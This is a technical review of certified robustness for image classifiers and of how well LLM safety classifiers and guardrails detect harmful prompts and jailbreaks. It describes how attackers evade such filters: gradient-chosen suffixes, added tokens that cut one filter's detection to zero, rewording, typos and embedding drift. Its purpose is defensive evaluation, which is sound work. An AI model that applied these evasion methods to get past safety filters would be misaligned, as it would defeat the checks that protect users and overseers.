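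The ten most robust networks do better than the average, trailing the best ordinary classifier by 5.9 points in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The gap is still 21.2 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy compared with ordinary training, but among adversarially trained networks, clean and robust accuracy have mostly risen together, as both the CIFAR-10 list and Singh and colleagues' table show.

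Whether robustness is worth the loss of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network gets 93.68% of clean pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones right. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.50% of clean pictures right but, like other undefended networks, presumably almost none of the attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust network is the better choice once more than about 7% of pictures come from an attacker. For the leading robust CIFAR-100 network, which gets 75.22% of clean pictures and 42.66% of attacked ones right, the threshold is about 33%. Few systems face attacks that often, although a single successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

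One way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy is to combine two networks. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust classifier and an accurate ordinary one, has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list. Its clean accuracy is almost 8 points higher than the leading single network's, and its robust accuracy is less than 1 point lower. Its developers measured the robust accuracy with their own adaptive attack, and it was only 0.11 points lower than under AutoAttack. The MeanSparse case suggests that an independent adaptive test would be useful.

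## Mathematical certificates for images and prompts

In research on adversarial examples, a certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit alters a system's answer to a given input. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. "Certified" can also mean that a system passed a set of tests, which shows only that it resisted the attacks in those tests. A better attack may still break it, as happened to DiffPure and the ensemble defence.

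A valid certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, so it can't overestimate robustness within its threat model. But the threat model can be very narrow, and the certificate doesn't cover any change outside it.

### Randomised smoothing

In 2019, randomised smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest possible version of its guarantee. The method builds a new "smoothed" classifier from any ordinary classifier f:

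1. Make many copies of the picture and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Classify every copy with f.
3. Return the class that gets the most votes.

Write pA for the probability that f gives the winning class on a noisy copy, and pB for the probability that it gives the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every picture within an ℓ2 distance of

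> R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

A change of that length, spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moves each pixel value by about 0.42 grey levels, less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. An attacker could instead put the whole change into one value and move that value by 163 levels. The noise is far larger, with a standard deviation of about 128 levels on every value.

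The proof works because the attacker can move the picture but can't choose the noise. Moving the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The attacker does the most damage if the copies that f gets wrong all lie on the side towards which the picture moves. Even then, the share of copies that f gets right is at least

> Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

In the example, this share falls from 90% to 74% for a change of length 0.32, and reaches 50% at 0.64, where the vote is tied. The proof doesn't depend on how f works, so it holds whether or not f has useful gradients. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

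Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence, and use 1 minus this bound for pB.
4. If the bound on pA is above 0.5, report the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

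Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound on pA is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, so they certified only 500. Researchers still use small samples. For example, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports certificates for 250 ImageNet photographs.

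### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. These are Cohen and colleagues' best results on ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 as f.

| ℓ2 radius | Accuracy on clean pictures | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
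| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

The σ listed for a radius of 2 is probably a misprint for 1.00, since 100,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above about 1.9. More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to recognise, so clean accuracy falls.

These percentages are lower bounds on robust accuracy, so they look low next to scores measured by attack. The best ConvNeXt-T that Singh and colleagues trained kept 48.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 2, compared with the 19% that Cohen and colleagues certified. Some of that gap comes from the newer network and its adversarial training. The rest could be robustness that smoothing can't prove, or adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

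Later teams raised certified accuracy by removing the noise before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that uses a diffusion model to denoise each copy in a single step. The proof holds for any f, so f can be the denoiser and classifier combined, and the classifier no longer has to be trained on noisy pictures. However, the denoiser's mistakes produce pictures unlike those the classifier learned from. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on the noise that caused the most damaging mistakes, and they report record certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

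DiffPure also adds noise and removes it, but it classifies the result of a single draw. The smoothing certificate covers only the majority vote over many draws, so it doesn't apply to DiffPure's reported scores.

### New pictures and other kinds of change

Each certificate applies to one picture and the pictures close to it. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how often the classifier will be correct and certifiable on new pictures from the same source. If certified accuracy is 49% on 500 randomly chosen photographs, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, puts the true rate at 43.5% or higher with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to photographs from a different source, for which the rate could be anything.

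Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) proved in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that the true rate is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within the limit. Their proof assumes that no change within the limit alters a picture's correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues' study of human accuracy suggests that this assumption sometimes fails on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but it is much safer at an average of 0.42 grey levels.

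A developer can also certify each new picture as it arrives and refuse to answer when the check fails. If the picture passes and the attacker has changed it by no more than the certified radius, the answer is the same as for the original. Smoothing is too slow for this in most systems. Mangal and colleagues prefer networks designed to limit how much a small change in the input can change the class scores. If the winning class leads by Δ, and each unit of ℓ2 change can reduce that lead by at most K, the certified radius is at least Δ/K. The developer works out K in advance, so the check takes very little time.

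A certified answer can still be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that ignores the picture and always favours the same class with probability 0.75, so every picture gets a certificate even though most of the answers are wrong. An attacker who changes a picture by more than the certified radius may also produce one whose wrong label has its own certificate. The system can't detect this because it never sees the original. Cullen and colleagues add that attackers can use the certified radii to guide their search, and recommend showing the radii only to trusted users.

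A certificate in one norm gives little protection in another. An ℓ2 radius of R covers ℓ∞ changes only up to R/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. The radius of 0.64 in the example covers ℓ∞ changes up to 0.42/255, about a tenth of RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255. Covering that budget would take an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in Cohen and colleagues' table.

Rotations and shifts are even worse, because turning a photograph slightly can change most of its pixel values by a large amount. Mangal and colleagues point out that developers can put the limit on the angle instead and certify a range of rotations. That requires a separate proof, and developers have to think of rotations in advance.

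### Erase-and-check for prompts

People who want harmful answers from a language model have no need to keep their changes small or hard to notice. One attack from 2023 adds a string of nonsense to a harmful request and uses gradients to choose the string. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, designed a certified defence against added text, called erase-and-check. It uses a safety classifier, or filter, which labels prompts as harmful or harmless. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the developer chooses the largest number of tokens to erase, d. The simplest version works like this:

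1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Remove the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

Suppose an attacker adds 12 tokens to a harmful request of 15 tokens. After 12 removals, the filter sees the original request. If it recognises that request as harmful, the system blocks the prompt, whatever the added tokens were. For harmful prompts P and any added text s of at most d tokens, this gives

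> detection rate of erase-and-check on P + s ≥ detection rate of the filter on P

The guarantee can be calculated from the filter's detection rate on unaltered harmful prompts, without running an attack. Kumar and colleagues used AdvBench, a public collection of harmful prompts. With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified detection rate was 92% on 520 prompts. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 prompts kept out of training.

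The proof matters a great deal because Kumar and colleagues made the DistilBERT filter, when used without erase-and-check, label every harmful prompt as safe by adding 20 tokens.

A filter that blocks everything would also have a certified detection rate of 100%, so harmless prompts need a separate test. When erasing up to 20 tokens from the end, erase-and-check let through 97% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT. These rates were measured on prompts written by ChatGPT and are not guaranteed by a proof. Each additional shortened version of a prompt that the filter checks is another chance for a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged each of 21 versions with an independent probability of 1%, it would block 19% of harmless prompts. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem for DistilBERT by including shortened harmless prompts in its training.

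The guarantee takes much more computation if the attacker can put text anywhere in the prompt. The table shows how many versions of a 50-token prompt, including the attacker's tokens, the filter has to check if it erases up to 20 tokens.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block, anywhere | 811 |
| Scattered through the prompt | More than 100 trillion |

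With DistilBERT, Kumar and colleagues' procedure took an average of 0.30 seconds per harmless prompt when it erased single blocks of up to 20 tokens. When it erased scattered tokens, they tested only up to six, which already took 28 seconds per prompt. They also tried checking a random 30% of the versions with tokens removed from the end. This took less than 0.03 seconds and caught more than 90% of attacked prompts, but the proof no longer applies because the sample may leave out the version with exactly the attack removed.

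### The filter's own detection rate

Erase-and-check removes the effect of the added text but doesn't help the filter recognise that the original request is harmful. If a filter detects 95% of the harmful prompts in a public test suite, erase-and-check guarantees at least 95% detection on that suite when an attacker adds up to d tokens. If the same filter detects only 40% of a new set of harmful prompts, the guarantee on that set is 40%. The proof is valid in both cases, and real filters often detect a smaller share of harmful prompts outside public suites.

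An attacker who rewords the request, translates it or replaces one word has written a new prompt in this sense, and erase-and-check can no longer recover the original text. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work. The guarantee also covers at most d added tokens, so it wouldn't apply to a long role-play scenario wrapped around the request.

### Certified guardrails in 2025 and 2026

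SmoothLLM, another early defence, adapts smoothing to prompts. It makes N copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the language model on all of them and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a formal version of its certificate. If the attack fails on each copy with probability q, then for an odd N

> chance that the defence holds = sum over all t > N/2 of C(N, t) · qᵗ · (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

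where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies and q = 0.8, the defence holds 98.8% of the time. But if an attack survives most character changes, so that q is 0.2, the vote holds only 1.2% of the time and makes the attack more reliable.

To calculate q, the proof assumes the attack is a suffix that stops working once at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a curve fitted to two known attacks, one of which rewrites prompts in natural language. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but a new attack might follow a different curve, so the certificate now depends partly on which attacks the researchers tried. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) points out that the certificates for both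 SmoothLLM and erase-and-check don't apply when an attack doesn't meet the conditions of their proofs.

Certified Semantic Smoothing, from *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), also covers replaced tokens. It divides the input into a fixed part and a part the attacker can change, and certifies against a limited number of changed tokens in the second part. The method makes copies of the input, hides random tokens in each, and combines the model's answers.

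A made-up example shows how hiding tokens can give a guarantee. Suppose the changeable part of a harmful prompt has 50 tokens, each copy of the prompt shows a random 10 of them, and the model refuses 95% of the copies. An attacker who replaces two tokens affects only the 36% of copies that show at least one of them. The model must still refuse at least 59% of copies, so the majority vote is still a refusal. Replacing three tokens affects almost 50% of copies, so only 45% are certain to be refused and the guarantee fails. Rewording a request usually replaces far more than three tokens.

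Cheng and colleagues report that their defence cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts. The 1.2% was measured and is not part of the certificate. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also adapts smoothing and claims a guarantee on the probability that the defence succeeds.

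Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to certify meaning instead of counting changed tokens. A filter converts a prompt into a long list of numbers x, and its last layer turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The team ran 10,000 toxic prompts through three filters of their own, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew a box around the resulting points. If the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ in each direction, and the weights are wᵢ with a constant b, the lowest weighted sum anywhere inside it is

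> lowest sum = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If the score at that point is above the filter's threshold, the filter flags every prompt in the box. All three filters failed this check, even with several smaller boxes. The Llama filter failed despite 98.5% accuracy on 200 test prompts.

A box can fail because it contains space that no real prompt would reach. But some of the toxic prompts used to build the boxes were real failures, with scores between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds of 0.37 to 0.80. Running the filters on all 10,000 prompts would also have found them.

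Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated how much of each distribution lay above the filter's threshold. The results were 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These "probabilistic certificates" are much weaker than a proof that covers every change, because they depend on how well the fitted distribution matches real prompts. BERT's 55% casts some doubt on that match, since the filter detected 86% of the toxic prompts in the ordinary test. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its certificate to 100%, but the filter then flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test prompts.

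Even a successful certificate of this kind would cover only the last layer. Nobody could tell in advance whether a reworded prompt would fall inside the box, and kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 prompts would have no certificate.

### The case for narrow guarantees

Mangal and colleagues defend narrow certificates mainly because they end the cycle in which one team publishes a defence and another breaks it. They also consider resistance to tiny changes a minimum requirement for a safe model, and they doubt that anyone can define a broader limit precisely enough to prove anything about it. A developer could use a second neural network to judge whether two pictures look alike, but an attacker might then fool both networks at once.

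Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee can improve security, but they worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other protections, and they warn of "security theater". They note that a small organisation may be able to satisfy its auditors just by recording its certificates. The auditors would then be accepting proofs about individual inputs as evidence that the whole system is secure.

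Erase-and-check with the DistilBERT filter is good evidence for the defenders. It stopped an attack that had cut detection from 100% to zero, and did so for every possible string of the allowed length. Such strings are particularly useful to attackers because software can generate them and one string can work on many requests and several models. An attacker can still reword the request, but must find a wording the filter misses. The case for image certificates is weaker when the radius is as small as 0.64, because someone who can submit a digital file can make changes ten times larger that most people still wouldn't notice.

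## Safety classifiers scored on public prompt sets

The erase-and-check guarantee depends on its filter's detection rate, which developers usually measure on published lists of prompts. The best filters score above 90% on some of these lists, but much lower on some prompts written later.

Most of these filters are guardrail models. A developer makes one by further training a language model, often a fairly small one, on prompts and replies that people or other models have labelled harmful or harmless. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) notes that most available guardrail models were trained on datasets derived from the same collection of conversations, HH-RLHF. In February 2025, Meta's Llama Guard series accounted for 87% of guardrail downloads from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

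### Detection, false alarms and F1

A tester runs the filter on labelled prompts and calculates four figures:

> detection rate (or recall) = harmful prompts flagged / all harmful prompts
>
> false-alarm rate = harmless prompts flagged / all harmless prompts
>
> precision = harmful prompts flagged / all prompts flagged
>
> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested 14 models on 79,331 texts from four public datasets, 54.7% of them harmful. Alibaba's Qwen Guard had the highest detection rate, 84.0%, with a precision of 68.8% and an F1 of 75.6%. These figures imply it also flagged about 46% of the harmless texts. A filter that flagged every text would have had an F1 of 70.7%, higher than the scores of eight of the 14 models.

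Precision and F1 also depend on the share of prompts that are harmful. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set that is half harmful, its precision is 99%. If only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, then among 100,000 prompts the filter correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 999, so its precision is about 9%. The detection and false-alarm rates don't change with this share, which makes them more useful to someone choosing a filter.

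A safety classifier's score depends on which prompts the tester picks and how the tester reads the classifier's answers. Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as harmful. Counting it as harmless would have lowered the detection rate from 84.0% to 46.8% and moved the model from first place to tenth. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) also counted the label as harmful when they tested a larger model from the same family, Qwen3Guard-8B, but they found no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts. They had chosen plainly harmless requests, whereas Harsh and colleagues took all their harmless texts from a dataset of snippets with varying degrees of toxicity.

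### A published list as a stored attack

A published prompt set has the same weakness as the stored adversarial pictures from the 2017 competition, because nobody wrote the prompts to fool the filter being tested. Some come from automated searches for prompts that make one particular chatbot misbehave, and Waibl and colleagues argue that such prompts reveal as much about that chatbot as about the filter. Developers may also train on a published list, either on purpose or by accidentally collecting it with other web data, which researchers call contamination.

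Unlike with images, no perturbation budget limits which prompts an attacker may use, so there is no true worst-case accuracy for a score to overestimate. The detection rate is correct for the prompts in the set, but how well it predicts the rate on other prompts is an open question.

### A 57-point drop on new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that the large gaps may come from contamination and recommends judging guardrails mainly by how well they generalise.

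However, the two groups of prompts are not comparable, because about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones (10 out of 145). A filter that lets everything through would therefore score 32 points higher on the public prompts without having memorised any of them.

Young also reports each model's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts. These figures and the scores for the two groups are enough to calculate the detection rate within each group to within a few points. The results are ranges because each model may have classified anywhere from 0 to 10 of the new harmless prompts correctly.

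| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts detected, public | Harmful prompts detected, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

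LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point accuracy gap came almost entirely from the mix of prompts, since the model detected about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups. ShieldGemma-9B's 28-point gap shrinks to between 0 and 9 points. But Qwen3Guard-8B did detect far fewer of the new harmful prompts.

A small gap between scores on public and new prompts is also a poor reason to choose a filter. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B detected about half of the harmful prompts in each group, while the newer Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B did about as well on the new ones and much better on the public ones. The older model's low score partly reflects unusable answers. Young reports that it correctly blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and let through 12.5%, so more than a third of its answers to harmful prompts apparently contained no clear verdict. In 11.1% of all its answers, it replied to the prompt like a chatbot instead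 of classifying it.

Contamination could explain Qwen3Guard-8B's drop, but so could the greater difficulty of the new prompts. More than half of the new harmful prompts are presented as business or research requests, and Young prints at least one that an honest person could plausibly send. Young acknowledges writing attacks that seemed likely to succeed and accepts that the results cannot prove contamination. The small number of new prompts is less of a concern, because the stated margin of error of 8.2 points is far too small to explain a 57-point drop.

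Waibl and colleagues' results suggest that novelty alone did not cause the drop. They tested Qwen3Guard-8B on 1,100 harmful requests. About 420 came from public datasets, and the rest were new: they wrote 300 by hand and generated 380 with a language model. The filter flagged 94.9% of the requests. Even if all of its roughly 56 misses were new prompts, it caught about 92% of the new ones. The requests were undisguised, so the filter can recognise open harm in wording it has never seen. The two studies may also have scored answers differently, since Young mentions "safe" and "unsafe" but not "controversial" when describing how the filters' answers were read.

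Classifiers may still have memorised jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. Young's public prompts include 700 jailbreaks, many of which had circulated online for years. Waibl and colleagues tested Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a small jailbreak detector, on one of the same public collections, and its larger version detected 93.1%. It detected only about 18% of their own jailbreak set, based on the results for each technique. GPT-5.2, a general language model that they asked to judge the prompts, detected 84% of each set, so the new set was not harder for every system. Prompt Guard 2 had evidently learned something specific to jailbreaks like those in the public collection, but these results don't show whether it had memorised the prompts themselves or only their style.

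### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A cleaner test needs control over what a filter has seen in training, so Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained new filters. Each one applies logistic regression to a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a prompt. Logistic regression is a simple method that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Fomin, who works at the AI security company Zenity, collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, instructions hidden in emails or other data, and harmless text.

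The usual test splits every dataset into two parts, trains on one part and tests on the other. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing:

1. Set one dataset aside completely.
2. Train the filter on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat with each dataset in turn, and pool the results.

The main measure was AUC, the probability that the filter scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 on the usual test and 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out testing. This 8.4-point drop means the filter put 8.8% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 0.4%, 22 times as many. Across four language models, the gap between the two tests ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

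For six datasets that come with their own test prompts, Fomin also compared accuracy with and without the rest of the dataset in training.

| Dataset left out | Accuracy when training includes the dataset | Accuracy when it does not | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (mixed attacks) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire (mixed attacks) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
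| enron (ordinary emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (mixed attacks) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard (mixed attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small gaps between them mean little. The datasets that are hard for a filter also vary by language model. A filter using Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in one dataset it was not trained on, while the equivalent filter for Qwen-3.5-2B detected none of them.

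Fomin's explanation is that the filters partly learned to recognise datasets. Six of the datasets contain only harmful prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a filter that can identify a prompt's dataset can often classify the prompt correctly without relying on whether its content is harmful. For example, emails in the style of the enron collection are always harmless in these datasets. A separate classifier trained to name a prompt's dataset was right 96.6% of the time, which shows that the datasets are easy to tell apart.

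To find such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a large number of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in a filter trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out, the feature's retention is

> rⱼ = the lowest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i

A retention near 1 means the filter relies on the feature whichever dataset is missing, while a low retention means the feature's usefulness depends on one particular dataset. One feature that fired much more often on harmful prompts kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a retention below 0.5, and Fomin counts these as shortcuts. The share ranges from 14% to 56% with other reasonable cut-offs.

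Removing those 14 features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carry the same information, so Fomin does not claim that the 14 features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and removing the directions that best identify the dataset, changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that indicate harm, so removing the dataset directions also removes some information about harm.

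Some of the gap has other causes. A filter trained without the password-extraction data has no examples of that kind of attack, so it would do worse even without shortcuts. The pooled AUC also compares scores from different filters, whose scales may not match exactly. But the gap was 12.5 points on five datasets with a more balanced mix of harmful and harmless prompts, so it does not come only from datasets with a single label.

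New prompts can contain shortcuts too. Waibl and colleagues generated some of their prompts with a modified model from the company Mistral, and found that another Mistral model scored about 97% as a filter, well ahead of the rest. After a different model paraphrased the generated prompts, the Mistral filter's score fell to 94%, while the other filters' scores barely changed. The Mistral filter had probably been responding to traces of the generating model's writing style.

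### Harmless requests in suspicious wording

Giving a filter harmless requests in the style of an attack can show whether it has learned content or style. BELLS, a benchmark for independent tests of safety filters, included this test in its design. *BELLS* (Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, 2024) proposed including failures that filters had never encountered, to give developers a reason to build more general filters. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) then tested several commercial and open filters on prompts that varied in how harmful they were and whether they used a jailbreak.

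Some specialised filters flagged any question in a known jailbreak format, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but missed dangerous questions asked directly. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard detected none of the direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories. General language models did better when Mariaccia and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was harmful.

The BELLS score does not penalise the hot chocolate mistake because it leaves out harmless requests in jailbreak form, which the team considered ambiguous. The team's post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, gives 25% of the weight to detecting jailbreaks, 25% to detecting direct harmful requests and 50% to avoiding false alarms on direct harmless ones. A filter that flags every jailbreak format and nothing else would score 75%.

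The successor, *BELLS-O*, reports false alarms on such requests. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, had the highest average detection rate (95.3%) on four sets of jailbreaks, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests in the same formats. The median false-alarm rate was 50.4% for five specialised detectors and 14.2% for 14 general language models.

The conclusion from 2025 no longer holds for direct requests. Qwen3Guard-8B detected 94.9% of harmful direct requests, and the best general model detected 93.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, but Qwen3Guard-8B was almost four times as fast. The earlier team tested only a handful of specialised filters in early 2025, so both the choice of filters and later progress may explain the change.

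### Random changes and chosen ones

Like all of these tests, the first part of Bassani and Sanchez's study uses prompts that the tester fixed in advance. The researchers automatically altered 100 explicitly harmful prompts, for example by adding a random typing error to each important word. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1% of the original prompts and 6% to 13% of the misspelled ones, depending on the kind of error. These figures measure the effect of random changes like those a careless typist might make.

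Bassani and Sanchez then counted a prompt as missed if any of the five kinds of error got it past the filter. The miss rate rose to 20% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 8% to 50% for Llama Guard 2. These higher rates apply to an attacker who can try several versions and keep the one that works. Athalye and colleagues recommend the same calculation for images, using the most effective attack on each one. The attack is still weak, because the five versions were random and were not adjusted in response to the filter's outputs. When Bassani and Sanchez added a single token chosen to mislead, the 15 models in the study missed the prompt 44.5% of the time on average.

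IBM's Granite Guardian models missed at most 5% of harmful prompts with typing errors, even when only the version of each prompt that best evaded detection counted. But they also flagged many harmless prompts with the same kinds of error, which suggests that the odd spelling itself triggered the flags. Without Bassani and Sanchez's control group of 100 harmless prompts, the low miss rate would have looked like robustness. Each group had 100 prompts, so one prompt changes a rate by a percentage point, and small differences between models are unreliable.

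A safety classifier's input can also change even if the prompt doesn't. Some classifiers use an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text, and a developer may update the language model without retraining the classifier. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this by shifting the embeddings. A shift of magnitude 0.02, which they equate to a turn of about one degree, lowered the classifier's AUC from 85% to 50%, no better than guessing. The classifier was still highly confident in 72% of its errors, so a developer who monitored only its confidence might not notice the failure.

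Random shifts to the embedding simulate drift between model versions, with no opponent choosing the direction. The large effect is surprising because random shifts this small should mostly cancel out, as random noise does in an image classifier. The effect would be less surprising if 0.02 were the typical shift in each number of the embedding. For an embedding of length 1 with 4,096 numbers, the total shift would then have a length of about 1.3, longer than the embedding itself. Real updates also change a model in systematic ways that random shifts may not imitate. A developer can check for the problem directly by rerunning the labelled prompts after each update.

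### Hidden prompts and retraining

The obvious remedy for contamination is to keep the test prompts secret. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses a hidden prompt set for its AILuminate safety benchmark. Mariaccia and colleagues withheld most of the BELLS prompts, partly to stop developers from training on them. The datasets for BELLS's successor are available to researchers on request, which makes its results easier to check but increases the risk that the prompts will leak.

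The filters in Fomin's study scored an AUC of 0.997 on test prompts they had never seen, because those prompts came from the same datasets as the training data. Keeping test prompts secret does not solve this problem. If a benchmark publishes half of its prompts for practice and hides the other half, a filter can learn the style of the published half and do well on both, so the hidden prompts need to come from different writers and sources. Outsiders also can't check the labels on hidden prompts, and testing a filter that runs on a company's servers means sending the prompts to that company. A hidden set is also fixed, so it cannot measure how well a filter works against someone who adjusts their prompts in response to its answers.

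Developers can also update the filter as new attacks appear. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a system that the Chinese security company Sangfor has used since April 2026 to retrain a guardrail model with 1.7 billion parameters. It looks for two kinds of failure, new jailbreak techniques and kinds of harm that the filter has not learned about:

1. For jailbreaks, Sangfor's security staff collect examples from customers, their own tests and published research. For new kinds of harm, software also searches customers' conversations for groups of at least 30 that are unlike anything in the training data.
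2. The staff confirm that the filter has a real weakness.
3. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless.
4. The system keeps more of the examples that the current filter gets wrong, retrains the filter and tests it before putting it into service.

The system includes harmless examples so that the filter can't succeed by flagging a request's form or subject alone. For a new jailbreak technique, it rewrites harmless requests in the same form. For a new kind of harm, such as helping people gamble, it writes harmless requests on the same subject.

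Ming and colleagues report that an update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about 2 hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours under the earlier manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. These are the company's own figures, and it counted a threat as handled if the new filter passed the company's tests for that threat.

The process starts only after someone notices an attack, so the first people to use that attack may already have succeeded. The automatic search also misses harmful conversations that resemble the training data, and new ones that occur fewer than 30 times. An attacker who uses a technique sparingly may therefore never trigger an update.

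## Safety classifiers facing attackers who adapt

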